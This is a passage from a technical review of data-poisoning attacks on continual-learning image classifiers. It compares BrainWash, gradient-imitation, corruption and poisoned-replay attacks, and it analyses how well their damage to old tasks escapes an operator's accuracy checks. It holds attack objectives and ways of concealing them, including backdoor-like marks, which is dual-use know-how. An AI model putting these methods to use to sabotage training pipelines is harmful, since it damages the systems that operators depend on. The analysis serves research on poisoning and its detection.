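The attack was much less precisely targeted on Split MNIST. With EWC, an attack on task 1 lowered accuracy on that task by 4.9 points but lowered accuracy on task 2, which the attacker was trying to protect, by 15.8. With SI, an attack on task 2 lowered its accuracy by 4.8 points, while random noise alone lowered it by 3.2. In the attack run, accuracy also fell by 13.8 points on task 4 and rose by 12.4 on task 3.

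Han and colleagues attribute this to the similar shapes of many digits (1 and 7, or 3 and 8). Parameters that matter for one pair of digits then matter for another, so an attack on one task raises or lowers accuracy on the others. In permuted MNIST, each task scrambles the pixels in its own order, so tasks have less in common and an attacker can more easily target one with less effect on the others. The tasks a real system learns in sequence tend to share features, so they are probably more like the split digits.

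The victims also performed poorly before the attack. After clean training, EWC scored 43.2% on task 1 and 12.5% on task 3, where guessing between two digits would give 50%. The attack therefore had little task 1 accuracy left to destroy. EWC's average over the five tasks was 64.2%, close to the 63.0% that van de Ven and colleagues found for it in domain-incremental learning. Han and colleagues had said they wanted learners that prevent forgetting and still do well on all their past tasks, but the victims did neither on this benchmark. They report one figure per result with no measure of spread, so changes of a few points are hard to interpret on either benchmark.

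The attack also requires the training data for every task, the victim's parameters, and a simulation of the victim that uses the same continual-learning method. Damaging the target task requires only that task's data, but the distillation term needs examples from all the other old tasks. So the attacker has all the old data that, according to the same paper, the operator lacks. That could happen if one supplier had delivered every task's data and kept copies, but it is a strong assumption for an attack whose stealth depends on the operator no longer having the data.

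### BrainWash and its two attackers

Abbasi and colleagues drop that assumption, since their attacker has the victim's parameters but no old data.

To replace the old data, the attacker reconstructs stand-ins from the model itself, a technique called model inversion. The attacker searches for images that the model confidently assigns to a given old class. Many meaningless images would meet that condition, so the attacker also favours images that look smooth and natural and that produce the same average internal activity as the original training data. Many networks store those averages as part of their parameters.

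The stand-ins work about as well as real old data. Against EWC on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, forgetting was 5.2 points on clean data, 28.8 when the attacker used the stand-ins and 28.2 when the attacker had real old data. With simpler stand-ins, made without the extra preferences, it was 23.6. Deleting old data therefore does little to protect a model from an attacker who can read its parameters, and it stops the operator from testing old tasks.

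The attacker then solves the nested problem

$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} L\big(\hat D_t;\theta(\delta)\big)\;-\;c\,L\big(D_T;\theta(\delta)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta} L(D_T+\delta;\theta)$$

The noise $\delta$ can change each input value by at most ε. $D_T$ is the clean data for the new task, $D_T+\delta$ is the poisoned version that the victim receives, and $\hat D_t$ is the set of stand-ins for old task $t$. On the right, the victim trains on the poisoned data to get parameters $\theta(\delta)$. On the left, the attacker looks for the noise that makes those parameters perform as badly as possible on the old tasks.

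The two attackers differ in the weight $c$. For the reckless attacker, $c$ is zero, so only the damage counts. For the cautious attacker, $c$ is positive, which adds a penalty for any noise that makes the victim perform worse on clean images from the new task.

An exact solution would require following the effect of every altered pixel through a whole training run, so Abbasi and colleagues simulate only a very short stretch of training at a time. The simulated victim has no penalty for moving important parameters, because the attacker doesn't know which method the real victim uses. The poison still worked against five regularization methods: EWC, memory aware synapses (MAS), Riemannian walk (RWALK), and the more recent AFEC and ANCL.

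### What the new task lost

The experiments used CIFAR-100 and two datasets of somewhat larger images, miniImageNet and tiny ImageNet, with ten classes per task. The attacker poisoned the entire last task, far more than the 1 to 20% poisoned in the gradient-imitation experiments. The table shows some of the results for ε = 0.1. BWT is in points, and the new-task columns give accuracy on clean images in percent.

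| Dataset and method | BWT: clean | BWT: noise | BWT: cautious | BWT: reckless | New task: clean | New task: noise | New task: cautious | New task: reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, EWC | −5.2 | −5.1 | −9.5 | −12.6 | 68.3 | 67.0 | 58.8 | 51.0 |
| CIFAR-100, MAS | −1.8 | −1.8 | −5.8 | −6.4 | 62.6 | 67.7 | 61.4 | 53.7 |
| CIFAR-100, RWALK | −6.0 | −5.1 | −16.3 | −14.5 | 70.1 | 68.5 | 55.8 | 62.8 |
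| miniImageNet, EWC | −3.9 | −1.5 | −15.0 | −23.1 | 56.8 | 64.2 | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| miniImageNet, ANCL | −1.8 | −2.2 | −6.7 | −5.3 | 74.5 | 68.5 | 34.8 | 29.5 |
| tiny ImageNet, RWALK | −14.1 | −14.6 | −25.9 | −25.7 | 40.6 | 39.6 | 38.8 | 44.2 |

Against EWC on CIFAR-100, the more cautious version of the attack left new-task accuracy 7.8 points higher than the less cautious version did, but caused 3.1 points less forgetting. It was still easy to notice, because new-task accuracy ended 9.5 points below the clean run.

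The cautious attack on MAS came closest to full concealment. Accuracy on the new task fell from 62.6% to 61.4%, and the nine old tasks lost an extra 4 points on average. However, the same learner reached 67.7% on the new task with random noise. Noise is unlikely to have improved accuracy by 5 points, so the clean figure of 62.6% may come from an unlucky run, and the attack may have lowered new-task accuracy by more than 1.2 points.

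The reckless attack on RWALK with tiny ImageNet raised new-task accuracy from 40.6% to 44.2%, while BWT fell from −14.1 to −25.7. An operator who saw only the new task would have preferred the poisoned model. The rise could easily be chance, since it is the only one among the study's 60 attacked results, the study reports no error bars, and the learner had the lowest clean accuracy. Random noise at the same ε changed new-task accuracy by between −12.7 and +7.4 points. In the same setting, the cautious attacker, who was trying to protect new-task accuracy, lowered it to 38.8%.

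### The price of caution

Individual rows are too noisy to show how much forgetting an attacker gives up by being cautious, so the next table averages the results of Abbasi and colleagues over all 15 combinations of method and dataset. Extra forgetting is the fall in BWT compared with the clean run, and both columns are in points.

| Alteration | Extra forgetting | Loss on the new task |
|---|---|---|
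| Random noise, ε = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cautious, ε = 0.1 | 7.6 | 14.7 |
| Reckless, ε = 0.1 | 10.7 | 21.3 |
| Random noise, ε = 0.3 | 10.1 | 13.1 |
| Cautious, ε = 0.3 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Reckless, ε = 0.3 | 23.5 | 35.2 |

At an ε of 0.1, caution reduced the accuracy loss on the new task by about 31% and the extra forgetting by about 29%. A weaker reckless attack might have had much the same effect. Caution was more useful at an ε of 0.3, where it reduced forgetting by only 2.7 points and the new-task loss by 8 points, but the remaining loss of 27 points would be hard to hide.

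The cautious attack also does not always behave as its objective suggests. If both attackers solved their optimization problems exactly, the reckless one would do at least as much damage to the stand-ins as the cautious one, because damage is its only objective. But the cautious attack caused more forgetting in 9 of the 30 comparisons, and it left lower accuracy on the new task in 5 of the 30. The attacker's approximations, differences between the simulated victim and the real one, or chance variation between runs may explain these results. The trade-off between damage and concealment therefore appears in the averages, but an attacker could not rely on it in any particular case.

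Random noise at 0.1 caused almost no forgetting, so nearly all of the attacks' damage at that level came from the designed pattern of their noise. At 0.3, random noise caused about half as much extra forgetting as the cautious attack, and against RWALK on CIFAR-100 it caused more forgetting than the reckless attack, with a BWT of −25.5 compared with −21.6.

Random noise at 0.3 also caused more forgetting than the cautious attack at 0.1, and it lowered new-task accuracy slightly less. The noise would be no easier to notice for an operator who checks only accuracy, but much easier for anyone who looks at the images, because the changes can be three times as large.

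Older poisoning attacks designed for other purposes also caused considerable forgetting. Abbasi and colleagues tested three of them against EWC on CIFAR-100. Unlearnable Examples, which is meant to make data useless for training, reduced new-task accuracy to 3.7%, below the 10% expected from guessing, and lowered BWT to −21.4. MetaPoison left new-task accuracy higher, at 35.3%, and caused slightly more forgetting, with a BWT of −22.9. The cautious attack at 0.3 improved on both results, with 42.2% accuracy on the new task and a BWT of −24.7, so its specialized design gives it a modest advantage.

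BWT averages forgetting over the old tasks, so it can make the attack look weaker as the sequence grows. When Abbasi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks, poisoning the 10th caused an average of 16.1 points of extra forgetting and poisoning the 20th caused 11.9. The first figure covers 9 old tasks and the second covers 19, so the total accuracy lost rose from about 145 points to about 226. Abbasi and colleagues link the drop in the average to the poison's smaller share of all the training data.

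### Stronger penalties and stored examples

Abbasi and colleagues tested whether a stronger EWC penalty, which makes the model change less, would also make it learn less from poison. They trained EWC on nine clean CIFAR-100 tasks at several settings of the penalty strength λ, then poisoned the tenth. The attack increased forgetting at every setting. High values of λ weakened the attack slightly but made the learner considerably worse overall.

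Pawlak and colleagues found the opposite, that stronger regularization increased the damage to old tasks, but they tested a very different attack. The two results need not conflict, and neither is a reason to use a stronger penalty as a defence.

Replaying real stored examples made the attack less effective. With 1,000 stored images and the reckless attack at ε = 0.3, BWT fell from −18.9 to −23.1 in a standard replay learner and from −9.8 to −16.6 in a variant called ER-ACE. That is 4.2 and 6.8 points of extra forgetting, compared with 23.9 for EWC at the same ε, though the comparison is rough because the replay learners faced the harder class-incremental test. New-task accuracy fell by 17.4 and 25.0 points, so the attack was highly visible and did little damage. An attacker who could also read the stored images raised the extra forgetting to 8.8 points in the standard learner but hardly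 increased it in ER-ACE.

Abbasi and colleagues conclude that BrainWash remains effective against replay. It still causes forgetting, but these results are for the reckless attacker and don't show that a cautious one could do useful damage unnoticed. The amount of forgetting also depended on the network. Against ANCL, the attack caused 30.3 points of extra forgetting in the network used for the main experiments and 10.6 in another design.

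### Would an operator notice ten missing points?

Under the cautious attack, EWC scored 58.8%, compared with 68.3% in a clean run. An operator without a clean run would see only the first figure. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so the model has clearly learned the task. Testing on more images would not help much, because with 1,000 images the standard error would already be only about 1.5 points. Pawlak and colleagues point out that nobody can tell beforehand how well a model should do on an unfamiliar task.

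The best substitute for a clean run is the operator's record of the model's accuracy on each earlier task when it first learned that task. A score of 58.8% would stand out if nine earlier tasks had all scored between 66% and 70%, but not if they had ranged from 55% to 80%. Abbasi and colleagues do not report these scores, so their results don't show which case is more typical. The comparison should work best when each update brings more of the same kind of data, and worst when the tasks differ in difficulty. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) found that poison in one task can also make a later, clean task harder to learn, so the batch with a suspiciously low score may not be the poisoned one.

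The operator may not even see the 58.8%, because it was measured on clean images of the new task. An operator who receives all the new data from one supplier would normally validate on part of the same delivery. If the attacker has poisoned the whole delivery, the validation images are poisoned too.

Pawlak and colleagues tested this situation with their image corruptions on CIFAR-100. Without poison, accuracy was almost the same on the validation images and on a separate clean test set. With poison, it still looked reasonable on the validation images but was much lower on the clean test set. The shortfall can be about as large as the one in BrainWash. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, blurring every image of a task lowered clean accuracy on it from 67.2% to 56.3%. Nobody has reported the same comparison for BrainWash, whose noise is less uniform than a blur, so it is unknown how much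 of its shortfall would disappear in this way.

Models that start from a large pretrained network may show a smaller shortfall in accuracy. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* tested a pretrained image model in which only the last layer kept learning. When the attacker poisoned 10 of 100 tasks, the study found the model's accuracy curve "deceptively stable", with no clear sign of an attack. A smaller network trained from scratch was less stable. The pretrained features probably limit both the damage and its visible signs.

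A ten-point shortfall would therefore probably go unnoticed unless the operator had a run of similar tasks to compare it with, or some clean images of the new task from another source. The larger losses in the BrainWash experiments would be harder to miss. When the cautious attack cut ANCL's new-task accuracy on miniImageNet from 74.5% to 34.8%, an operator used to scores in the seventies would have had good reason to investigate, even though the old tasks had lost only an extra 4.9 points on average. By contrast, the attack on permuted MNIST lowered accuracy by 30 points on task 1 but by less than one on task 5, so even an operator with a clean reference run would have learned almost nothing by comparing the two task 5 scores.

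## Why accuracy on the new task can rise

Correct labels help preserve new-task accuracy during a clean-label attack, but they do not explain why it sometimes rises. The clearest rise is in Liu and Ditzler's test of generative replay on Rotation MNIST, where the attacker targeted task 1 by poisoning tasks 4 and 5. With clean data, the learner's final accuracy was 93.3% on task 1 and 94.5% on task 5. The table gives its final accuracy in percent when poison made up 1, 3 or 5% of the data.

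| Poison | Task 1: 1% | Task 1: 3% | Task 1: 5% | Task 5: 1% | Task 5: 3% | Task 5: 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, white-box | 87.3 | 84.7 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| Altered, gray-box | 88.0 | 85.5 | 85.0 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Altered, black-box | 89.4 | 88.2 | 87.0 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 96.8 |
| Mislabelled | 49.6 | 22.4 | 16.5 | 94.7 | 94.2 | 93.6 |

At the lowest white-box dose, task 1 lost 6 points while the error rate on task 5 fell from 5.5% to 3.0%.

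Four possible explanations for the rise in new-task accuracy are worth testing. The poison may restore some of the learning ability that the model lost by protecting old tasks, or it may act as data augmentation. The accuracy score may also be misleading. Finally, the rise may come from chance or from a difference in how the clean and poisoned runs were trained.

### Lost plasticity, given back

Protecting old tasks usually makes a new one harder to learn. If poison weakens the protection, the new task may benefit. A model with a single parameter shows how this could work:

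$$L(\theta) = (\theta-1)^2 + \lambda\,\theta^2$$

The first term is the new task's loss, which is lowest at θ = 1. The second term protects the old task by pulling θ back towards 0, where training on that task left it. Training settles at θ = 1/(1+λ). With λ = 1, θ is 0.5, halfway between the two tasks, and both squared terms are 0.25.

Now suppose the poison pushes θ towards 1 hard enough to cancel three quarters of the pull. This has the same effect as lowering λ to 0.25, so θ moves to 0.8. The new-task loss falls to 0.04, while θ², which represents the damage to the old task, rises to 0.64.

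| Share of the pull cancelled | θ | New-task loss | Old-task damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Three quarters | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| All | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Seven sixths | 1.20 | 0.04 | 1.44 |

Once the whole pull is gone, the new task has nothing more to gain. A harder push overshoots, and both tasks get worse. The same limit holds for any number of parameters. If $\theta_{\text{free}}$ is the setting with the lowest loss on clean new-task data, then

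$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{free}}) \le L_{\text{new}}(\theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Unprotected training optimizes toward $\theta_{\text{free}}$, so cancelling the protection cannot do better than unprotected training at its best. This limit is only approximate for accuracy on unseen examples, since a penalty occasionally helps a model generalize. But if a poisoned learner clearly beats unprotected training on the same clean task, the plasticity regained by cancelling the protection can't be the whole reason.

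With only one parameter, however, any push towards 1 that harms the old task must help the new one. Real learners have many parameters, so poison can damage the old task by changing parameters that are irrelevant to the new task, without improving accuracy on it. Gradient-imitation attacks are not designed to help the new task, so any help would be accidental. The cautious version of BrainWash includes the new task in its objective, but it usually lowered new-task accuracy anyway.

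### How much plasticity there is to give back

The possible gain in new-task accuracy depends on how much protection against forgetting lowers that accuracy. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, measured this effect in large pretrained image models, without any poison. They compared plain low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to each frozen weight matrix, with a version protected by EWC.

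The plasticity score is the accuracy on each task just after learning it, divided by the accuracy of a model trained on that task alone, then averaged across tasks. The stability score is the share of each old task's best accuracy that remains at the end. Both scores are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Images | Stability: plain | Stability: EWC | Plasticity: plain | Plasticity: EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
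| CIFAR-100 | 87.6 | 94.5 | 98.9 | 98.0 |
| DomainNet | 81.3 | 91.5 | 97.9 | 93.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 78.6 | 95.6 | 99.6 | 93.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 85.6 | 89.5 | 97.6 | 92.8 |

EWC lowered plasticity by between 1 and 6 points, so poison that removed all of its protection could raise the average score by only about that much. The effects of other forms of protection varied more widely. One lowered plasticity by 25 points on ImageNet-A, and another left plasticity on DomainNet slightly higher than plain LoRA did. The loss of plasticity also depends on how well the penalty identifies important parameters. When Zheng and colleagues calculated importance once in advance, over the whole network, CIFAR-100 plasticity dropped to 94.7 and stability was lower too.

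Protecting old tasks does not always reduce accuracy on the new one. In Han and colleagues' permuted MNIST experiment, EWC scored 97.0% on the clean new task and plain training scored 95.2%, so EWC had caused no loss of plasticity that an attack could reverse.

Such gains should be easier to find with the penalty methods on Rotation MNIST. On clean data, Liu and Ditzler's learners reached only 66% on task 5 with EWC, 62% with online EWC and 75% with SI. In the 2022 study by Li and Ditzler, a network of the same size reached 88 to 90% on the newest rotation. Liu and Ditzler set their EWC penalties more than six times as high and their SI penalty three times as high. The studies may have differed in other ways, but the stronger penalties probably account for much of the gap. If so, the poison could have restored 10 or even 20 points of lost accuracy.

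The poison did little to raise accuracy on the new task. The later study reports 27 results for altered examples against these learners, covering three methods, three doses and three levels of attacker knowledge. Accuracy on task 5 was above the clean run in 8 of them and below it in 19. The largest gain was 1.3 points, with SI. With online EWC, all nine results were lower, by 1.5 to 4.7 points, even though accuracy on task 1 fell by as much as 12 points. The poison worked against the protection of earlier tasks, but evidently not in ways that helped the model learn the new one.

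### Does this account fit the replay result?

Generative replay also holds back learning on the new task, because by task 5 real new data usually gets only a fifth of the weight. This may be why task 5 scored 2 points lower than tasks 3 and 4 in the clean run, even though it was learned most recently. A convolutional network trained on one rotation alone would normally reach about 99%, so a rise to 97% is within the limit derived above.

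The rest of the pattern fits this explanation poorly, because larger losses on the old task did not bring larger gains on the new one. Across the nine results for altered examples, accuracy on task 1 fell by 3.9 to 9.9 points, while accuracy on task 5 rose by 2.2 to 2.6 points.

Replay was probably still giving most of its protection at 1% poison. If the poison had already cancelled nearly all of that protection, the one-parameter model would predict more damage for almost no extra gain, since moving θ from 0.9 to 1.0 lowers the new-task loss by only 0.01 but raises the damage from 0.81 to 1. But task 1 accuracy should then have been close to what plain training would leave, and it was still 83 to 89%. The penalty methods, which give at least some protection, kept only 54 to 65% on the clean version of this benchmark, though in a different network.

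The results with mislabelled examples also count against this explanation. These examples cut task 1 accuracy to as little as 16.5%, yet task 5 accuracy rose by at most 0.2 points and fell by 0.9 at the highest dose. If forgetting the old task were enough to raise accuracy on the new one, task 5 should have improved most here.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because wrong labels may redirect the protection without weakening it. Replayed examples keep four fifths of the weight whether their labels are right or wrong. In the one-parameter model, mislabelling them is like moving the protected value from 0 to 3 while leaving λ at 1. Training then settles at θ = 2, where the old-task damage is 4 and the new-task loss has risen to 1. The mislabelled results are therefore compatible with the plasticity account. But they show that a large loss on task 1 is no evidence that the learner has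 recovered any plasticity, so the replay result gives the account little support. Recovered plasticity may explain part of the rise, but is unlikely to explain most of it.

### Altered images as extra training material

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples with their original labels, so the model learns to give the same answer despite the changes. Clean-label poison also consists of altered examples with their original labels, so an attacker may accidentally improve accuracy on the new task.

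Adding deliberately misleading examples to the training set can improve a classifier's performance. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers altered inputs to fool particle-physics classifiers and added them to the training set, with up to one altered input for every clean one. Performance on clean test data improved in all ten runs, by about one percentage point on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two classes.

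Other kinds of augmentation have much larger effects, in both directions. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares five methods on unaltered test images. On CIFAR-100, the best raised accuracy by 9.9 points and the worst lowered it by 26.1. On ImageNet, all five lowered it. One method raised accuracy by 4.8 points on Tiny ImageNet but lowered it by 9.3 on CIFAR-10. So a change that leaves labels correct may raise or lower accuracy, and the same change can do either depending on the data.

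The main difficulty with the replay result is the number of altered images. If each task used all 60,000 of MNIST's training images, 1% would be 600. It would be odd for so few to remove almost half the errors, and odder still for five times as many to do no better. The particle-physics experiment needed up to a hundred times that proportion for a smaller gain, though on a different measure.

The effect also did not appear on Liu and Ditzler's other replay benchmarks. Task 5 accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the clean run on Split MNIST, where accuracy of 98% left little room to improve. It rose by at most 0.7 points on Split SVHN and did not rise on Split CIFAR-10. Augmentation might be expected to help most on small photographs, since three of the five methods in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* added more than 5 points on CIFAR-10.

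Augmentation is a more plausible explanation for the small gains that Li and Ditzler found on MNIST Fellowship. The gain on the newest task rose from 0.4 points at 5% poison to 1.0 at 20% with SI, and from 0.5 at 5% to 1.2 at 15% with EWC. With Online EWC, however, the largest gain, 1.7 points, came at the lowest dose. But the damage to task 1 also grew with the dose, so returned plasticity would produce much the same trend.

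Random noise could help to separate the two explanations because it can augment the data but isn't aimed at the old task. Neither gradient-imitation study reports a run with random noise, but Abbasi and colleagues do. In one case, EWC on miniImageNet, weak noise raised new-task accuracy from 56.8% to 64.2% without increasing forgetting, which fell on average from 3.9 points to 1.5. But noise of this strength raised new-task accuracy in only 4 of their 15 combinations of method and dataset, so it was not a reliable form of augmentation.

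### Chance, or a different clean run

Chance could explain the rise under BrainWash with RWALK on tiny ImageNet, but not the replay result. The clean and 1% white-box poison figures for replay differ by 2.5 points, and their 95% intervals are only ±0.1 and ±0.07 points. The gap was similar at every other dose and level of attacker knowledge.

These intervals measure only how much repeated runs of the same set-up vary, and all nine gains are measured against a single clean figure. If the clean runs used a slightly different version of the network or trained for a different length of time, every comparison would contain the same error. The apparent gain would be about the same at every dose and for every attacker, as it is in the table. Accuracy on Task 4 was also higher than in the clean run in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 1.1 points.

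Two points weigh against this explanation. First, the mislabelled runs finished close to the clean figure on task 5, so either they shared the clean runs' set-up or the wrong labels happened to cancel the error. Second, the other three benchmarks show no such offset. Liu and Ditzler do not discuss the rise, and nothing in their description of the experiment suggests a mismatch.

A difference in set-up still seems the simplest explanation for such a constant gain, but this is a guess. Repeating the clean run with the code used for the poisoned runs would test it. If task 5 again scored 94.5%, a run with random noise in place of the poison would show whether the altered images help as augmentation, and a run without replay would show how much replay had reduced plasticity.

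### Three accuracies for one task

A rise can also be an artefact of the examples used for testing. Accuracy on the newest task can be measured in at least three ways, and poison can affect each measurement differently.

| Accuracy measured on | What can inflate it | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The training examples | Memorizing individual examples | Only the delivered data |
| Held-out examples from the same poisoned source | A false pattern that runs through the whole delivery | Part of the delivery, kept out of training |
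| Clean held-out examples | Neither of these, though the model may still favour some answers | A second source that the attacker cannot reach |

Suppose a supplier blurs every cat picture in a delivery of cat and dog pictures. A model can learn to call blurred pictures cats and sharp ones dogs. It then scores 100% on the training pictures and on any the operator held out from the same delivery. On clean pictures, which are all sharp, it always answers "dog" and scores 50%. Holding out pictures protects against memorizing but not against this kind of shortcut.

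The rises described above are not artefacts of this kind. Li and Ditzler say they tested on clean validation sets, as do Liu and Ditzler, and Abbasi and colleagues measured new-task accuracy on clean images.

### Ordinary image corruptions

Pawlak and colleagues study an attacker who has only one task's data and no access to the model, and so uses standard image corruptions such as blur, noise or low contrast. Their study, which appeared in 2025 and in conference proceedings in 2026, also proposes a detector for poisoned tasks.

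The simplest attack applies one corruption to every image in the task. A second version, called "bait", corrupts only half of the task's classes. As with the blurred cats, the model can then learn to tell corrupted images from clean ones instead of learning to tell the classes apart.

The main experiments used class-incremental learning without stored examples. The learners were EWC and learning without forgetting (LwF), which trains the updated model to give the same outputs on the new images as it did before the update. For comparison, Pawlak and colleagues trained ordinary networks on all the classes together. The table shows percent accuracy on clean test images after the full sequence of tasks, when the attacker had blurred the images for one task in the middle. Each figure is the average of five runs.

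| Learner and images | Blurred classes | Poisoned task | Earlier tasks | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, CIFAR-10 | None | 93.6 | 93.4 | 92.4 |
| | All | 0.1 | 94.1 | 93.1 |
| | Half | 46.2 | 93.8 | 92.7 |
| LwF, CIFAR-10 | None | 50.2 | 62.3 | 63.9 |
| | All | 39.9 | 59.1 | 65.4 |
| | Half | 41.9 | 43.8 | 50.2 |
| EWC, CIFAR-10 | None | 20.0 | 11.6 | 24.0 |
| | All | 4.2 | 15.0 | 29.5 |
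| | Half | 16.7 | 3.7 | 24.9 |
| LwF, tiny ImageNet | None | 47.3 | 23.0 | 65.9 |
| | All | 23.3 | 12.5 | 58.6 |
| | Half | 33.9 | 17.5 | 62.0 |

When two of the ten classes were blurred in joint training, the network scored 0.1% on clean images of those classes, probably because it had learned that only blurred images belonged to them. Its accuracy on the other eight classes hardly changed. The continual learner trained on the two blurred classes by themselves. It could not use blur to tell them apart, so it had to learn something about their contents, and its accuracy on them fell by only 10 points. However, it had no clean images of earlier classes to help it retain what it had learned about them.

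On CIFAR-10, bait harmed LwF far more than blurring every class did, although it altered only half as many images. Earlier tasks lost 18.5 points and later tasks 13.7. Pawlak and colleagues suggest that the false pattern interferes with later learning more than a uniform change does. On tiny ImageNet, however, blurring every class did more harm than bait to both earlier and later tasks, which they attribute to the larger number of classes.

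Using five kinds of corruption at once was generally less effective than using one. By the end, the five-corruption attacks on Tiny ImageNet had lowered accuracy on earlier tasks by little more than a point.

Pawlak and colleagues describe the mildest corruptions as a kind of augmentation, but they do not report that these improved the new task. The mildest corruptions changed accuracy on the poisoned task slightly and had little effect on the others. To do serious damage with bait, the attacker had to corrupt nearly all the images in the chosen classes. Corrupting 80% of them was much less effective than corrupting 100%, perhaps because the remaining clean images contradicted the false pattern.

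These attacks usually lowered accuracy on the poisoned task, often by more than on old tasks. On CIFAR-10, bait cut LwF's accuracy on the poisoned task from 67.2% to 45.8%, measured just after LwF learned that task. On tiny ImageNet, blurring every class cut it from 75.8% to 43.5%.

The one clear exception was EWC on CIFAR-10, where bait raised accuracy on the newly learned task from 34.3% to 40.6% while accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 22.2% to 6.3%. The test images were clean, so even an operator with a trusted test set for the new task would have preferred the poisoned model.

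In class-incremental testing, the model chooses among old and new classes for every answer, so a model that gives new-class answers more often will score higher on the new task and lower on old ones. The rise in new-task accuracy therefore probably does not mean that the model learned the new task better. Bait can cause this bias. In one CIFAR-10 example, Pawlak and colleagues found that the attacked model almost never predicted the corrupted class and predicted its uncorrupted partner far too often, including for images of other classes. Always answering with the uncorrupted class would score 50% on the two-class task, more than EWC's 40.6%.

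Blurring both classes instead lowered EWC's accuracy on the new task by 14.6 points and raised it on earlier tasks by 3.5, which also suggests that the attacks were shifting answers between old and new classes. Separate scores for each new class could reveal such a bias, because the average can rise even when the model hardly ever recognizes one of the two. The gain from bait was gone by the end of the sequence, when EWC scored 16.7% on the poisoned task, compared with 20.0% after clean training.

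## Damage that appears later or only on marked inputs

The attacks described so far do their damage during the poisoned update, so an operator who tests every task right afterwards will find it. That test can miss delayed damage, which appears only after the model has trained on another task, and trigger-dependent damage, which appears only on inputs that carry the attacker's mark, however long the operator waits.

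| Kind of damage | Ordinary old-task test right after the poisoned update | Same test after the next update | Test on marked inputs right after the poisoned update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Loss visible | Loss visible | Not needed |
| Delayed | Normal | Loss visible | Errors visible |
| Trigger-dependent | Normal | Normal | Errors visible |

### Forgetting that waits for the next task

*Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* (Kang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) demonstrates delayed damage. The model it attacks uses generative replay, with a separate generator for each task that produces both images and labels. The attacker can alter only the current task's data and cannot see inside the classifier or the generators.

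The attack aims to be effective, stealthy and robust. It is effective if the classifier forgets the poisoned task soon after it starts learning the next one, and stealthy if accuracy on the poisoned task stays high while the classifier is training on it. It is robust if it still works despite defences that filter the data or repair the model.

Wrong labels alone are not stealthy. When Kang and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels on Split MNIST, accuracy on the current task fell below 20% from the second task onwards, compared with about 100% on clean data. (The drop is surprisingly large, since three quarters of the labels were still right, and they do not explain it.)

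The attack adds a faint pattern to each mislabelled image, calculated from that image. Some correctly labelled images carry a pattern meant for a different image, which teaches the classifier to give the wrong answer only when image and pattern match. At this stage the classifier has a backdoor but has forgotten nothing, and it gets ordinary test images right because they have no pattern.

The generator then drops the marks, because it reproduces the regular features of its training images but has difficulty learning a pattern that changes with every image. Suppose 250 of task 1's 1,000 training images have a wrong label and a mark. If the generator keeps the labels but loses the marks, about 250 of every 1,000 replayed images will have a wrong label and no mark to distinguish them. While the classifier learns task 2, these examples train it to misclassify ordinary images from task 1.

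Pawlak and colleagues call this a postponed label-switching attack. Kang and colleagues poisoned every task in their experiments, but the mechanism should also work if the next task's data are clean. Accuracy on task 1 could then collapse during an update on clean data, and the operator might blame whoever supplied that data, not the poisoned data.

### How much the classifier lost

Kang and colleagues tested the attack on five image benchmarks, usually mislabelling and marking a quarter of each task's images. On Split MNIST, accuracy on each task was close to 100% while that task was current and fell to around 25% afterwards. On Split CIFAR-10, clean replay had preserved some accuracy on old tasks, and the attack reduced it to 0% without lowering accuracy on the current task.

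Another benchmark has two tasks, clothing and then digits, which share the same ten labels. The classifier scored 93% on clothing after first learning it. After it learned digits, its accuracy on clothing was 66% with clean replay, 17% with poisoned replay and 14% with no replay, so the attack removed almost all the benefit of replay. With a different type of generator, accuracy on clothing was 27% with poisoned replay. The attack also increased forgetting on permuted MNIST and on a sequence of ten tasks made from handwritten letters and digits.

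Smaller doses gave less consistent results. When the attacker mislabelled 15% of the images, accuracy on past Split MNIST tasks fell to 30%, but at 5% it stayed above 70%. In another experiment at 5%, the attacker planned the poison using a substitute classifier with a different architecture from the victim's. Accuracy fell from 90% to 35%. A mismatched substitute should not make the attack stronger, so the outcome at this dose may depend heavily on the network or on chance.

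The main attack is stealthy only if the operator relies on accuracy. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, someone who checks 20 random training images has a 0.3% chance of seeing no mislabelled ones. If 5% are wrong, the chance is 36%.

Some direct evidence supports the proposed mechanism. After the fifth Split MNIST task, a separate classifier trained on clean digits disagreed with the labels of 24% of the replayed images, close to the share the attacker had mislabelled. However, a classifier that sees three right labels for every wrong one would normally still learn mostly right answers, so wrong labels alone may not explain a fall to 25%.

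Poor image quality may explain some of the disagreements. Kang and colleagues found that the generator tended to turn the marks into random noise. Only about a fifth of the disagreements were between the two digits of a single task, such as a 3 labelled as a 2. The rest were between digits from different tasks, which swapping labels within a task would not produce. The attacker may also have drawn wrong labels from other tasks, which the description of the method doesn't rule out.

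There is less evidence that the attack withstands defenses. Kang and colleagues tested a filter that discards the least typical replayed examples. The filter easily removed clean images with flipped labels, but under the attack, accuracy on past tasks stayed below 50% on Split MNIST and near zero on Split CIFAR-10. They did not test neural cleansing, a method that searches a model for a hidden mark, because earlier work found that it misses marks that vary with the image. An operator who looked at the replayed images would have seen other digits labelled "1".

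### When replay keeps the marks

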